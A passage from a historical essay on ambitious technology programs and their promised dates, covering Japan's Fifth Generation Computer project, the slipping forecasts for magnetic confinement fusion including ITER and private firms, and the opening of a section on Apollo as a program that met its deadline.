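Sticking to one objective would not necessarily have produced a useful aircraft. York thought that most of the roughly $900 million spent by 1959 had gone into shortcuts to an early flight, and only a very small part into reactors that might perform well. He wrote that the country was still at least four years from an airplane that could "just barely fly". Holding to the goal of early flight might have produced that airplane sooner, but a useful bomber needed better materials. The steady research that Oppenheimer and his colleagues had proposed in the 1940s was a more promising way to get them. Even that approach would probably have produced the bomber too late, because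 missiles were already taking over its role.

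## Milestones met while the goal was missed: Japan's Fifth Generation Computer project

Unlike the sponsors of the nuclear aircraft, who kept changing what they wanted, the leaders of Japan's Fifth Generation project chose one technical approach at the start and kept to it for eleven years. They met most of their engineering targets but never built the computer that the first planners had described.

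A committee of university and company engineers drew up the plan for Japan's industry ministry, MITI. The plan appeared in the *Preliminary Report on Study and Research on Fifth-Generation Computers 1979-1980* (1981) from JIPDEC, the nonprofit computing center that organized the study. The committee wanted computers for the 1990s that would converse in everyday language, translate, understand speech and pictures, and solve problems by reasoning from stored knowledge. Their intelligence was to "approach that of a human being", and engineers were to complete prototypes by 1990.

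The committee expected these computers to raise productivity in farming, offices, and services, save energy, and help Japan cope with an aging population. It even saw signs that modernized farms and fisheries could make the country self-sufficient in food.

Researchers had worked on machine translation and language understanding for years, but their programs still handled only small vocabularies and narrow subjects. The committee said this was because researchers tended to be satisfied once they had solved a problem in principle, computers designed for arithmetic were too slow at reasoning, and entering the necessary data took a lot of labor. It considered slow computers the worst obstacle and wanted to build better ones early in the project. If that diagnosis was wrong, engineers could meet every speed target without getting much closer to a machine that could converse.

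### Rules, facts and inferences per second

The planners chose logic programming as the link between the hardware and the software. In most programming languages, a programmer writes out the steps for the computer to follow. In logic programming, the programmer writes facts and rules, and the computer works out how to combine them to answer a question. A two-line program in Prolog, the language the project started with, looks like this:

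```
can_fly(X) :- bird(X).
bird(sparrow).
```

The first line means that X can fly if X is a bird, and the second means that a sparrow is a bird. If a user asks whether a sparrow can fly, the computer matches the question to the first line, so it then has to check whether a sparrow is a bird. It finds this in the second line and replies yes.

Each of those two matches counts as one logical inference, and engineers measured their machines' speed in logical inferences per second, or LIPS. A machine running at 100 million LIPS could in principle answer 50 million such questions a second. A high figure doesn't mean the rules are true or the answers are useful.

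*Perspectives on Fifth Generation Computing* (Gaines) gives an early target of 30,000 logical inferences per second (LIPS) for a single-processor machine, due in December 1983. The final prototype was to have about 1,000 processors and run at 100 million to 1 billion LIPS, at least 3,000 times as fast. The prototype goal comes from a summary by Koichi Furukawa, one of the project's leaders, which Kahaner passed on to American readers in *Fifth Generation Computer System (FGCS) summary* (1993).

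Prolog was poorly suited to so many processors. When one rule fails, it goes back and tries the next, which is hard to coordinate across hundreds of processors. Kazunori Ueda, a researcher on the project, designed a simpler language in which the computer commits to one rule and does not go back. His colleagues developed it into KL1, which they used for the rest of the project. Programmers gained parallel speed but lost Prolog's automatic search through alternatives.

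### What the engineers built

| Part of the plan | Target | Result by 1992 |
|---|---|---|
| Single-processor machine | 30,000 LIPS by December 1983 | About 500 machines, including later versions |
| Parallel machine | About 1,000 processors | Five models, the largest with 512 processors |
| Parallel speed | 100 million to 1 billion LIPS | About 100 million LIPS |
| Language | Logic language linking hardware and software | KL1 |
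| Operating system | Basic software for the new machines | PIMOS, about 133,000 lines of KL1 |
| Translation, speech and pictures | Part of the 1981 plan | Mostly dropped before work began |

The processor count comes from IPSJ Computer Museum's *Start of the 5th Generation Computer Project for Knowledge-Based Information Processing*. Wolfgang Bibel, a German computer scientist who evaluated the project, reported in *Evaluation Report on the FGCS Project* (1992) that the machines had reached 100 million LIPS. David Kahaner, who attended the same conference in June 1992, thought they were only on the verge of it. He added in the Office of Naval Research Asian Office's *Scientific Information Bulletin* (1992) that nobody yet knew whether a real application could sustain that speed. Even if Bibel was right, the engineers had reached only the bottom of the target range, with about half the planned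 processors, so calling the result a complete success would slightly overstate it.

MITI spent about ¥8 billion in the first three years, ¥22 billion in the next four and nearly ¥25 billion in the last four. Ishikawa puts the total at ¥54.15 billion. The eight participating companies lent researchers but had contributed no money by 1984, according to Creative Computing (1984). Their caution may have been an early sign that they did not expect products soon.

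The work took place at ICOT, a new research institute in Tokyo. It had about 40 researchers at first and about 100 by 1992, almost all under 35. Most returned to their employers after three or four years, so nearly 200 Japanese researchers worked there in all. ICOT's *Aim of the Project* declared the institute's prototype complete and ready for the "new and larger knowledge processing applications" that the public had been waiting for.

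### A smaller goal than the public expected

Kazuhiro Fuchi, ICOT's director, told the 1992 conference that the planners had reduced the goal before the project began. They dropped machine translation because nobody could complete a highly intelligent system in ten years, and because companies were already developing simpler ones. They also dropped most of the work on recognizing patterns such as speech and images, partly because MITI had just paid for a ten-year project on the subject.

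Fuchi said he did not think the 1981 announcement had been deceptive. He argued that a hopeful vision had been valuable when most people were pessimistic about artificial intelligence, and that the announcement had included the parallel inference machine. This is a fair defense of the engineers, since they could not fail at work they had never started, but a weaker defense of the announcement, because many people outside the project did not learn that the goal had shrunk.

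*'Fifth-Generation Computer' Makes U.S. Debut* (Los Angeles Times, 1989) reported that ICOT's parallel machine could not talk when ICOT first showed it in the United States. Fuchi said the main goal was now parallel processing and related programming, not language comprehension, and he considered progress toward that goal very satisfactory. The largest machine at the time had 64 processors.

### Why faster inference was not enough

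If a programmer adds the line `bird(penguin).` to the example above, the computer will conclude that penguins can fly. A faster computer will reach the same wrong conclusion. Someone has to write an exception for penguins, then for ostriches, chicks and birds with broken wings. A machine that converses about everyday life would need an enormous number of such rules and exceptions. In 1981 the committee had noticed the labor of entering data, but had ranked it below the shortage of computing power.

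By 1992, ICOT's researchers had fast machines and more than twenty demonstrations, including programs for designing chips, analyzing proteins and reasoning about legal cases. Kahaner found many of them interesting but saw few real applications. When he asked officials at Japanese companies how much the project had affected their industry, they politely answered "not much". These results did not fully test the approach, because programmers had written much of the KL1 software in only about two and a half years.

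ICOT also had trouble staying ahead on speed. Companies that sold ordinary processors to millions of customers could afford to keep improving them. Suppose special hardware runs logic programs ten times as fast as an ordinary processor, and ordinary processors double in speed every 21 months. The ordinary processors would catch up after about 3.32 doublings, or 70 months, which is just under six years.

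| Years after the special design is fixed | Speed of ordinary processors | Remaining advantage |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 10 times |
| 2 | 2.2 | 4.5 times |
| 4 | 4.9 | 2 times |
| 6 | 10.8 | None |

If engineers need four years to build the special machine, it will be only twice as fast as an ordinary one when it is finished. They can keep their lead by redesigning it often. ICOT did improve its machines, and Furukawa reported that the speed of a single processor quadrupled every three years on ordinary logic programs, though it rose more slowly on parallel programs. But each new version needed more public money, while sales paid for improvements to ordinary processors.

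Gaines had suggested that Japan's planners were looking for a mass market for chips, and that consumers would buy enough chips only if computers became much easier to use. The mass market did arrive, but people bought ordinary personal computers, and those sales helped pay for the processors that overtook ICOT's.

Special hardware also kept potential users away. ICOT's software needed ICOT's machines, so hardly anyone outside Japan could run it. MITI made the software free in 1992 and then paid for two more years of work, partly to adapt it to ordinary computers.

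### Committing to one approach

The 1981 plan was broader than the project that followed. It listed six new kinds of machine to study, including a logic programming machine and an improved version of the conventional design. It also called for repeated reviews to take account of new technology. ICOT's leaders replaced Prolog when it proved unsuitable, but they did not reconsider logic programming itself.

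Fuchi defended this choice as good scientific practice. He saw research as testing a hypothesis, and thought the hypothesis had to be as pure and clear as possible or nobody would know what the results meant. A single approach also let hardware and software teams work toward the same language, and Bibel thought betting exclusively on logic had been "a real bargain". But showing that large programs ran well in KL1 was not enough to test whether logic machines were better. ICOT would also have had to compare them with the best conventional systems on the same tasks.

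MITI had already seen a software project suffer from early technical choices. From 1976 to 1981 it provided ¥7.5 billion to 17 companies that were trying to automate software production. *Japanese Cooperative R&D Projects in Software Technology* (Cusumano, 1989) describes how they designed tools for PL/I, an uncommon programming language, and for running programs in batches. By the end of the project, most programmers preferred to write and correct programs interactively. The companies carried out their early plans anyway and finished with about 20 tools of limited use.

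### How the evaluators judged success

In June 1992, ICOT invited foreign researchers to a workshop to evaluate the project. Bibel's report described four ways to judge it.

| Point of view | Standard | Bibel's verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Accountant | Targets in the 1981 plan | All core milestones met, some other topics dropped |
| Journalist | What the public expected | Unfavorable press abroad, after exaggerated expectations |
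| Economist | Economic impact so far | "Total failure", with an impact close to zero |
| Scientist | What changed because of the project | Outstanding success |

Bibel judged the project as a scientist and argued that an economist's view made no sense for basic research, which needs many more years to pay off. He had known Fuchi since 1979, shared his belief in logic, and acknowledged that readers might consider him biased. His boldest claim was that logic programming made software production faster "by orders of magnitude". He based this on how much software ICOT had written, without a controlled comparison.

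The other evaluators praised different things. Treleaven (1992), in *Report on the Success of Japan's Fifth Generation Project*, called the project a major success and thought its most valuable part was the planning, which had brought experts together and built a consensus. Tick (1992), in *ICOT Evaluation Report*, emphasized training. He had worked at ICOT and saw engineers from rival companies cooperate, publish their results and earn doctorates. He also acknowledged that critics could call it naive to try to leap past ordinary microprocessors that were improving every year.

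Ehud Shapiro (1992), whose programming language had influenced KL1, compared the workshop to "well-orchestrated psychological warfare" against the two MITI officials present, because speaker after speaker praised the project and urged them to keep ICOT open. He joined in the praise and agreed that ICOT had reached its technological goals. But he had hoped that by 1992 logic programming would have proved superior beyond doubt and commercial applications would be well on their way, and neither had happened. He partly blamed a lack of time, but thought the main reason was that ICOT had developed applications in an artificial setting, away from people who needed them.

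Shapiro's disappointment is stronger evidence than the general praise, because he wanted the approach to succeed. Researchers who shared ICOT's interests were well qualified to judge whether its operating system worked, but less independent in judging whether the money was well spent. AI companies that grade their own alignment milestones have a similar conflict of interest.

### Whether commercial results were ever the aim

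Nakamura and Shibuya (1996), in *Japan's technology policy*, argued that critics had judged the project by the wrong standard. They wrote that strengthening Japanese industry was "never the goal" and that the main objective was basic research to benefit the international community. They concluded that the project had succeeded by that standard.

Some of the evidence supports them. Furukawa described a debate, before the project began, about moving Japan's national computer projects from catching up with foreign industry to riskier research that would benefit the world. ICOT published its results, and 75 foreign researchers from 12 countries took part. MITI also gave away more than 70 large programs.

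The project had commercial aims as well as scientific ones. The JIPDEC report listed meeting international competition among the purposes of the new computers. It said the project would help Japan's computer industry develop more creative technology and give the country bargaining power. The committee may have cared more about research than sales, but the benefits it described for farms, offices and older people required computers that people would use. Shapiro thought the project's international scientific impact was also smaller than its supporters had expected.

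### The alarm abroad

The American computer scientist Edward Feigenbaum and the writer Pamela McCorduck made the project famous in the West with their 1983 book *The Fifth Generation*. In Creative Computing (1984), they wrote that the Japanese machines were "going to be intelligent" and would learn, make decisions and understand speech and pictures. They expected Japanese companies to match or even double the government's spending. Feigenbaum was a pioneer of expert systems, programs that apply rules collected from specialists, so his field stood to gain from a larger American effort.

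Kahaner blamed the impossibly high expectations on Westerners. They did add to the excitement, but the JIPDEC committee itself had written about conversation, translation and nearly human intelligence.

Other governments and companies started similar programs. American companies formed a joint research company in Texas, the Microelectronics and Computer Technology Corporation. Watkins's *The Fifth Generation Project in Japan* reprints a New York Times report that the Defense Department also began a large program on intelligent systems, partly in response to Japan. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, announced this program in 1983 as the Strategic Computing Initiative and planned to spend about $600 million on it in the first five years.

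DARPA set yearly goals for a driverless military vehicle: following a road in 1985, then avoiding obstacles, and later crossing open country. The vehicle followed a road in 1985, though slowly, and later steered around obstacles. But DARPA ended the project in the late 1980s without a vehicle that soldiers could use. Here too, early milestones were a poor guide to the final result. In 2005, five driverless vehicles finished a 132-mile desert course in a DARPA race, so the goal was achievable, but it took much longer than planners had expected in 1983.

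Bibel called Britain's Alvey program another direct consequence of the Japanese project. It began in 1983, and the government and industry planned to spend about £350 million over five years on chips, software, knowledge-based systems and ways to make computers easier to use. One aim was to make British companies more competitive. In 1990 Fujitsu, a member of ICOT, bought control of ICL, Britain's largest computer maker and a participant in Alvey. Alvey had not been enough to keep ICL independent, though the sale doesn't show that the research was poor.

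### What neural networks show about the bet

Computers can now converse, translate and describe pictures, mainly by using neural networks. These programs learn from examples by adjusting millions or billions of numbers, so nobody has to write a rule for every case. Their success shows that the planners of 1981 had identified useful abilities and were right to expect parallel hardware to matter. It also suggests that they underestimated how hard it would be to supply a computer with knowledge.

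MITI could have chosen the right method, neural networks, in 1982 and still missed its date by decades. Treleaven thought they were then "a good seven years away". A practical way to train networks with several layers became popular only in 1986, and researchers still lacked the data and computing power that later systems needed. Treleaven also noticed that the plan for MITI's next ten-year program, Real World Computing, was almost the same as the Fifth Generation plan with "neural networks" in place of "logic". That program began in 1992, when fluent conversation with computers was still about thirty years away.

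Bibel's belief in special hardware has held up better than his belief in logic. Companies now run neural networks on specialized chips. These stay ahead of ordinary processors because customers buy enough of them to pay for frequent new designs, but ICOT's machines never sold in such numbers.

Treleaven went too far, though, in saying that the planners had no alternative to logic. Their own list included an improved conventional machine, which they could have kept developing and tested on the same applications. That might have shown MITI much sooner whether the special machines were worth their cost, though it would not have produced a talking computer by 1992.

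## Completion dates that keep moving: magnetic confinement fusion

MITI ended the Fifth Generation project after eleven years, so outsiders could compare the results with the plan. Fusion research has no such end date. In 1951 the physicist Lyman Spitzer won approval from the Atomic Energy Commission to build a series of fusion machines at Princeton. He expected to know within four years whether controlled fusion was possible. If it was, he hoped to have something close to a prototype power reactor running within a decade, according to *Will We Ever Get Fusion Power?* (2024), a history from the American think tank IFP. Seventy-five years later, nobody has built a fusion reactor that supplies electricity, although researchers have come much closer to the conditions such a reactor would need.

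### What a fusion reactor has to do

Fusion releases energy when two light nuclei join. Nuclei are positively charged and repel each other, so they join only if they collide very fast, which requires extremely hot fuel. The easiest fuel to fuse, a mix of deuterium and tritium, must be heated to 100 to 300 million °C. At that temperature it is a plasma, and touching a wall would cool it too much for fusion. Magnets can keep it away from the walls, because charged particles tend to follow magnetic field lines. Most large experiments use a Soviet design called the tokamak, a ring-shaped chamber in which a current through the plasma supplies part of the field.

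How close a plasma is to a useful reaction depends on its density, its temperature and its energy confinement time, which measures how slowly it loses heat. Physicists multiply the three to get the triple product. ITER's plasma should have 10²⁰ nuclei per cubic meter at 20 kiloelectronvolts (keV), or about 230 million °C, with a confinement time of 3.7 seconds. Its triple product would then be 10²⁰ × 20 × 3.7, or 7.4 × 10²¹ keV·s/m³.

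An American company, Commonwealth Fusion Systems, is building SPARC, a smaller tokamak than ITER with stronger magnets. Its plasma should be four times as dense as ITER's but hold its heat for only 0.77 seconds, giving a triple product of about 6.2 × 10²¹. Higher density can make up for a shorter confinement time, but neither density nor confinement time can make up for the wrong temperature.

The gain, called Q, is the fusion power divided by the heating power that enters the plasma. When deuterium and tritium fuse, a fifth of the energy goes to a helium nucleus, which stays in the plasma and heats it. A neutron carries off the rest. At Q = 5, the helium nuclei therefore heat the plasma as much as the external heaters do. A plasma that needs no external heating has reached ignition.

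### Real progress, imperfectly measured

*Continuing progress toward fusion energy breakeven and gain* (Wurzel and Hsu, 2025) collects published results from dozens of machines. Some of the main advances in tokamaks were as follows.

| Year | Tokamak | Triple product (keV·s/m³) |
|---|---|---|
| 1969 | T-3, Soviet Union | 2.0 × 10¹⁶ |
| 1976 | PLT, United States | 3.2 × 10¹⁸ |
| 1984 | Alcator C, United States | 1.2 × 10²⁰ |
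| 1991 | JET, Europe | 6.1 × 10²⁰ |
| 1995 | TFTR, United States | 7.9 × 10²⁰ |
| 2039 (planned) | ITER, France | 7.4 × 10²¹ |

The triple product rose almost 40,000-fold between 1969 and 1995, doubling about every 20 months. No tokamak has beaten the 1995 record, and ITER would have to exceed it about ninefold.

Fusion's supporters often compare this growth with the improvement of computer chips. IFP considers the comparison misleading, because a technology that barely works usually has to improve by a factor of thousands or millions before it is useful. The power of fission reactors, for example, rose 20-million-fold in their first twelve years. Fusion researchers also had to work out how hot plasmas behave, whereas the inventors of radio and the light bulb could build on decades of earlier science.

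An experiment can set a record for triple product without setting one for gain. TFTR set its record with a plasma at 43 keV, hotter than the best range for fusion, and its Q was only 0.16. JET reached a Q of 0.63 in 1997, still the highest for any tokamak, with a lower triple product. In 2023 JET set a record for fusion energy from a single experiment, 69 megajoules, at a Q of 0.37. Its researchers were testing longer pulses for ITER rather than trying to raise the gain. Only laser fusion, at the National Ignition Facility in California, has passed Q = 1, and that figure counts the energy of the laser light as the input, not the electricity used to make it.

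Some announcements of breakeven (Q = 1) were based on calculations. In 1992, JET's researchers reported an "extrapolated" Q of 1.14, and a Japanese team soon followed with 1.2. Both teams had used plasmas without tritium and estimated what they would have achieved with it. These estimates were useful for planning, and the researchers labeled them as extrapolations, but anyone who repeated the numbers without that label overstated what the experiments had achieved. JET's best result with tritium, five years later, was about half of its extrapolated figure.

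### Why a gain of ten is not a power station

Q leaves out the electricity a plant needs to run its own equipment. Suppose a plant delivers 50 megawatts (MW) of heat to the plasma, as ITER will. If the heaters are 40 percent efficient, they use 125 MW of electricity. The magnets, pumps and cooling use another 80 MW. The plant collects all the heat from the plasma, including the 50 MW from the heaters, and turns 40 percent of it into electricity.

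net electricity = 0.4 × 50 × (Q + 1) − 125 − 80

| Q | Fusion power | Electricity generated | Electricity used | Net electricity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 MW | 40 MW | 205 MW | −165 MW |
| 10 | 500 MW | 220 MW | 205 MW | 15 MW |
| 30 | 1,500 MW | 620 MW | 205 MW | 415 MW |

At Q = 1, the plant uses five times as much electricity as it generates. It doesn't generate as much as it uses until Q reaches about 9, and at Q = 10 it has only 15 MW left to sell. These results depend heavily on the assumptions. If the turbines were 35 percent efficient, the plant would use more electricity than it generated even at Q = 10. But a real plant would surround the plasma with lithium to make tritium, and reactions in the lithium could add about 27 percent to the fusion energy. That would raise the surplus at Q = 10 from 15 MW to about 70 MW.

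ITER will have no turbines and will not generate electricity. The claim that it will produce ten times as much power as it uses applies only to the plasma. It is easy to mistake this for the gain of a whole plant, because even informed writers shorten the definition. IFP, for example, defines Q as "the ratio of power out to power in" without saying which power. In the example above, a plant whose plasma has a gain of ten generates only 1.07 times the electricity it uses, so an honest announcement would give both numbers.

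### Forecasts since the 1950s

Official forecasts have put a working plant between 10 and 35 years away.

| Year | Forecast | Promised date | Years away |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1951 | Spitzer: prototype reactor | About 1961 | 10 |
| 1976 | US government plan, main case: demonstration plant | 1998 | 22 |
| 1980 | US law: demonstration plant | 2000 | 20 |
| 1990 | US advisory committee: demonstration plant | 2025 | 35 |
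| 2021 | US National Academies: pilot plant | 2040 | 19 |

The 1976 date comes from the *Fusion Power Program Plan* (1976) of ERDA, the agency that then ran American energy research. In 1980 Congress wrote the goal of a plant by 2000 into law (Nuclear News, 2002). By February 1985 the U.S. Department of Energy (1985) was describing that goal as part of an earlier period and changing its priorities. Five years later FPAC (1990), a committee advising the department, proposed 2025 for a demonstration plant and 2040 for a commercial one.

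GAO (1979) was more cautious and warned Congress not to rely on fusion to solve the country's energy problems in the near or middle term.

An old joke holds that fusion is thirty years away and always will be. Whether that is true depends on how fast the predicted date moves compared with the calendar. If forecasts follow a straight line, then

predicted date = a + b × year of prediction

The slope b is how many years the predicted date moves later for each year that passes. If b is 0, the date stays fixed and the wait shrinks by a year every year. If b is 1, the wait never shrinks. At any slope below 1, the predicted date eventually arrives. For a plant now predicted to be 30 years away, that takes 30 / (1 − b) years.

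| Slope b | Change in the wait every ten years | Time until the date arrives |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 years shorter | 30 years |
| 0.5 | 5 years shorter | 60 years |
| 0.75 | 2.5 years shorter | 120 years |
| 1 | None | Never |
| 2 | 10 years longer | Never |

The last row is a joke by a plasma physicist. Turchi (2022) recalled in *Fusion power's future* that when fusion research was 10 years old, the reactor was 10 years away, and when the research was 20 years old, the reactor was 20 years away.

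Rafelski and Steinmetz (2026), in *Science of Nuclear Fusion*, took forecasts made between 1986 and 2025 from other researchers' collections and fitted straight lines to them. They concluded that a conventional magnetic reactor would not be available in the foreseeable future. But they favor other approaches to fusion, and Rafelski is named on patents for some of them.

*How Many Years Away is Fusion Energy?* (Takeda, Keeley and Managi, 2023) collected 45 published statements about when fusion would arrive. Its straight-line fits imply that for each year that passed, the predicted date moved back by about 0.75 years for a demonstration plant and 0.57 years for a commercial one. If both trends continued, the demonstration plant would arrive around 2105 and the commercial plant around 2100. A commercial plant should not come before a demonstration plant, which is a good reason not to use the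 lines as forecasts. The statements were also too scattered to statistically distinguish either slope from 1, at which the predicted date would never get any closer.

A more basic problem with the data is that about a dozen of the 45 statements only repeat the joke that fusion is always decades away. Takeda and colleagues counted one of these as a 50-year forecast, although it came from a book whose author wanted to dispel that idea. They argued that anyone who repeats the joke probably agrees with it, but it is doubtful that this author did.

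Takeda and colleagues also fitted a curve, which matched the statements better. On that curve, a demonstration plant was 19.3 years away in 1992, 28.3 in 2002, 27.8 in 2012 and 17.8 in 2022. Converted to dates, those are roughly 2011, 2030, 2040 and 2040. The expected date slipped by nearly three decades in twenty years and then stopped moving. Perhaps forecasters have finally found the right date, but nobody can check until 2040. Many of the newer statements also come from companies that need investors. Takeda, too, has a stake in the industry, as chief strategist of a fusion startup, according to Gizmodo's *Why Is Fusion Energy Always 10 Years Away?*

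If the curve continued, a demonstration plant would arrive around 2031, more than seventy years before the date given by the straight line. The collection is a useful record of expectations, but it cannot be used to predict when fusion will work.

### Whether money was the reason

Fusion scientists often say that they missed their dates because governments never paid for the plan. ERDA's 1976 plan supports this explanation, because it tied each date to a budget. Its planners estimated that a demonstration reactor would cost roughly $15 billion in 1978 dollars and could start running between 1993 and 2005, depending on funding and progress. If budgets stayed level, an option people now call "fusion never", research would continue, but there was no specific plan to build the necessary test reactors.

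To finish by 1998, the government would have had to spend an average of about $700 million a year in 1978 dollars, but it spent far less. According to IFP, the budget was $316 million in 1977 and peaked at $468.5 million in 1984. Adjusted for consumer prices, these are about $340 million and $290 million in 1978 dollars, so the program had less buying power in 1984 than in 1977. OTA, the congressional office that assessed SDI's software, reported an estimated $341.4 million for 1987, or about $200 million in 1978 dollars.

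The cuts stopped work that the plan depended on. *Historical Perspective on the United States Fusion Program* notes that the country never built another major machine of this kind after TFTR, which started running in 1982. In California, officials mothballed a large machine of a different design the day after workers finished it, then canceled it in 1986 without running any experiments. The government canceled three proposed successors to TFTR in the 1990s. For fiscal 1996, Congress provided 40 percent less than the Energy Department had requested, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Congress and the Fusion Energy Sciences Program*. TFTR closed soon afterward.

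Paz-Soldan, who directs Columbia University's fusion center, calls this funding "sub-critical" in *Why Fusion was Always 30 Years Away* and says that the program stagnated for twenty years. His center would benefit from larger budgets, but the timing supports part of his argument. Adjusted for inflation, oil prices fell by almost 70 percent between 1981 and 1986, and the Reagan administration wanted companies to develop new reactors. Officials therefore had reasons to cut the budget that were unrelated to the program's results.

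The government never provided the money, so the country did not break a promise to finish by 1998, but the planners might still have been late with full funding. The machines that governments did pay for are a better test. Robert Hirsch, who took over the American program in 1972, wanted to reach breakeven within ten years, and TFTR was the tokamak meant to do it. Its best Q was 0.28, in 1994. Europe paid for JET, which was also designed for breakeven and reached a Q of 0.63. More money might have brought both machines into operation sooner, but once built, they still missed their main target.

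The $15 billion estimate may also have been far too low, because the planners were estimating the cost of reactors that nobody knew how to build. Nuclear power projects in Flyvbjerg's data cost an average of 120 percent more than planned, and an overrun of that size would have raised the cost to $33 billion.

### Surprises in the plasma

Spitzer's schedule failed long before the budget cuts. He had treated the plasma as independent particles moving smoothly along the magnetic field. His first machine reached only about half the temperature he expected, and the plasma escaped much faster than predicted. Currents and waves in the plasma were disturbing the field that was supposed to hold it. Spitzer planned for his third machine to reach 100 million degrees, but it reached about one million and held its plasma for a thousandth of a second.

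Bad measurements made matters worse. In the late 1950s, British scientists announced that they had achieved fusion in a machine called ZETA, but withdrew the claim a few months later. A few unusually fast particles had made the whole plasma look hot. When Soviet researchers reported temperatures of 10 million degrees in their tokamaks in 1968, scientists elsewhere suspected the same error. The next year, British scientists took a new laser thermometer to Moscow and confirmed the result. Laboratories around the world then started building tokamaks.

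Lucky discoveries also help explain the rapid rise in the triple product, and nobody could have scheduled them. In 1982 West German researchers happened on a way of running a tokamak that confined the plasma much better. In 1986 TFTR's operators accidentally doubled its confinement time after cleaning the chamber unusually thoroughly. For reasons they did not understand, the operators of Japan's JT-60 could not reproduce the German result until engineers rebuilt the machine.

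Without a full theory, engineers relied on patterns in earlier results. Doubling a tokamak's radius, for example, might quadruple its confinement time. These patterns helped planners better predict the next machine's performance, but they also led to larger and more expensive machines. Physicists can now model plasma turbulence much more accurately, so the designers of ITER and SPARC have better evidence than Spitzer had.

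### Materials and fuel

A power plant also has to withstand the neutrons it produces and make its own tritium, and the large tokamaks did little to test either. The neutrons pass through the magnetic field, weaken the surrounding structure and make it radioactive. The plant must slow them down to collect their energy and use them to turn lithium into tritium.

Rafelski and Steinmetz calculate that a plant supplying one gigawatt of electricity would use about 160 kilograms of tritium a year. That is about 440 grams a day, nearly five times what JET was licensed to store. Tritium is almost absent from nature, and half of any stock decays in about twelve years, so the plant has to make its own by hitting lithium with neutrons from the fusion reactions. Each reaction uses one tritium nucleus and releases one neutron, but the plant has to make about 1.05 new nuclei per reaction to cover losses.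 Since some neutrons will also miss the lithium, designers need materials that release extra neutrons when struck.

The two physicists doubt that magnetic reactors will ever do this economically. They prefer other methods, which may make them too pessimistic, but that preference does not affect how much fuel a plant needs. A larger budget in the 1980s could have paid for tests of materials and tritium production but could not have guaranteed their success, so the dates in the 1976 plan still depended on unsolved research problems.

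### ITER's four starting dates

ITER was meant to be the next step after JET and TFTR. Engineers completed the first full design in 1997, for a reactor that would produce 1,500 MW, reach ignition and cost $10 billion. Japan asked for a three-year delay, and in 1998 Congress told the Energy Department to leave the project. The remaining partners agreed on a smaller machine for about half the price, with a third of the power and no plan for ignition. The United States rejoined in 2003.

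| Plan | Fusion power | Planned start | Years away |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1997 | 1,500 MW | 2008 | 11 |
| 2006 | 500 MW | 2016 | 10 |
| 2016 | 500 MW | 2025 | 9 |
| 2024 | 500 MW | 2034 | 10 |

A straight line fitted to these dates has a slope of about 0.95, which means ITER's planned start has slipped by about 0.95 years for each year that passed. This is clearer evidence than a collection of jokes, because the dates all come from plans for one project. But there are only four dates, and "start" has not always meant the same thing. The machine planned for 2034 should be much more complete than the one planned for 2025. The date for deuterium-tritium operation, now 2039, has slipped more slowly.

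The 2024 plan also added about €5 billion to ITER's cost, as much as the 2001 estimate for the whole machine. The delays are hard to blame on a shortage of money alone, since the partners kept paying as the price rose.

Assembly in 2026 ran ahead of the 2024 plan. That is encouraging, but a two-year-old schedule is a mild test.

### The dates of private companies

Private companies have set much earlier dates than ITER's. In a 2022 industry survey cited by Takeda and colleagues, three out of four companies expected someone to generate fusion power during the 2030s. By 2023, the 43 private fusion companies had raised a total of $6.2 billion.

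Manheimer (2024), in *Fusion*, lists three companies that have already missed their dates. Helion, which collides rings of plasma at high speed, aimed for breakeven by 2017. Tri Alpha, now called TAE Technologies, expected a reactor between 2015 and 2020. In 2014, the defense company Lockheed Martin promised a prototype within five years. Manheimer is a retired naval researcher who wants the government to move money from magnetic to laser fusion, so his examples may not be typical. They still show that private money alone does not make fusion dates more reliable.

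Published measurements show how far off some of these dates were. TAE's best triple product in Wurzel and Hsu's tables is 2.3 × 10¹⁷, from 2021, about 1/3,400 of TFTR's record. The 2025 update added results from TAE and three other companies, but none from Helion. Helion may have made progress that the update doesn't include, since it covered only published results, but the lack of published results makes the company's dates harder for outsiders to judge.

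Commonwealth Fusion Systems has a stronger technical case, because SPARC is a tokamak and its designers can use decades of results from similar machines. The company has raised more than $2 billion, and in 2021 it demonstrated one of the powerful superconducting magnets that allow SPARC to be much smaller than ITER. But SPARC's schedule has also slipped. Wurzel and Hsu now list its planned results for 2027, later than in their first survey in 2022. Hsu works for an investment firm, which may make him more optimistic about the field, but the survey still records the delay.

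SPARC's original goal was a Q of at least 2. Reaching it would be a first for magnetic fusion and would show that strong magnets can replace some of ITER's size. But by the power balance above, a plant with a Q of 2 would still use far more electricity than it generated.

Even a fusion plant that sold electricity would not fulfill the promise of cheap energy. *Too cheap to meter?* (Böhnlein, Böse and colleagues, 2026) analyzed cost estimates from 56 publications and found that the expected price of fusion power depended on costs falling by more than 30 percent each time the number of plants doubled. A survey of experts had suggested 8 to 20 percent. Fission plant costs have historically fallen by 2 to 15 percent per doubling, and in some cases they rose as countries built more plants.

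## Dated goals that were met: Apollo and the Human Genome Project

The Shuttle, SDI, the nuclear aircraft, the Fifth Generation project and fusion all missed promises. A feature they share may look like a cause of failure even if successful programs have it too. Suppose 60 of 100 programs failed, and politicians had oversold 54 of those 60 and 36 of the 40 successes. Then 54 of the 90 oversold programs failed. That is 60 percent, the same rate as for all programs, so overselling would not help predict failure. Someone who studied only the failures would miss this, because they would see only that 90 percent of them had been oversold.

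The Apollo program and the Human Genome Project both met their target dates. These two successes can rule out some explanations of why other programs failed, though they can't prove what makes a program succeed.

### A political deadline that NASA kept

On May 25, 1961, President Kennedy asked Congress to commit to landing a man on the Moon and bringing him back safely before the decade ended. The United States then had 15 minutes of experience with human spaceflight. NASA did not choose its method, a small lander that would rejoin the main spacecraft in lunar orbit, until July 1962. Apollo 11 landed on July 20, 1969. Kennedy set the goal before engineers had a design, as Reagan did in 1983, so setting a goal that early does not by itself make a program fail.

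Engineers in 1961 understood the physics of flying to the Moon and were already developing the F-1, the engine that would power the first stage of the rocket. Unstable combustion still unexpectedly destroyed early F-1 engines, and engineers needed roughly 2,000 full-scale tests to solve the problem.

Kennedy estimated that the speeded-up space program would cost an extra $7 billion to $9 billion over five years. NASA's administrator, James Webb, gave a figure of about $20 billion for the landing, well above his engineers' estimates, and Apollo eventually cost about $25 billion. NASA's share of federal spending peaked at more than 4 percent in 1966. Apollo met its deadline partly because the government let the cost rise.

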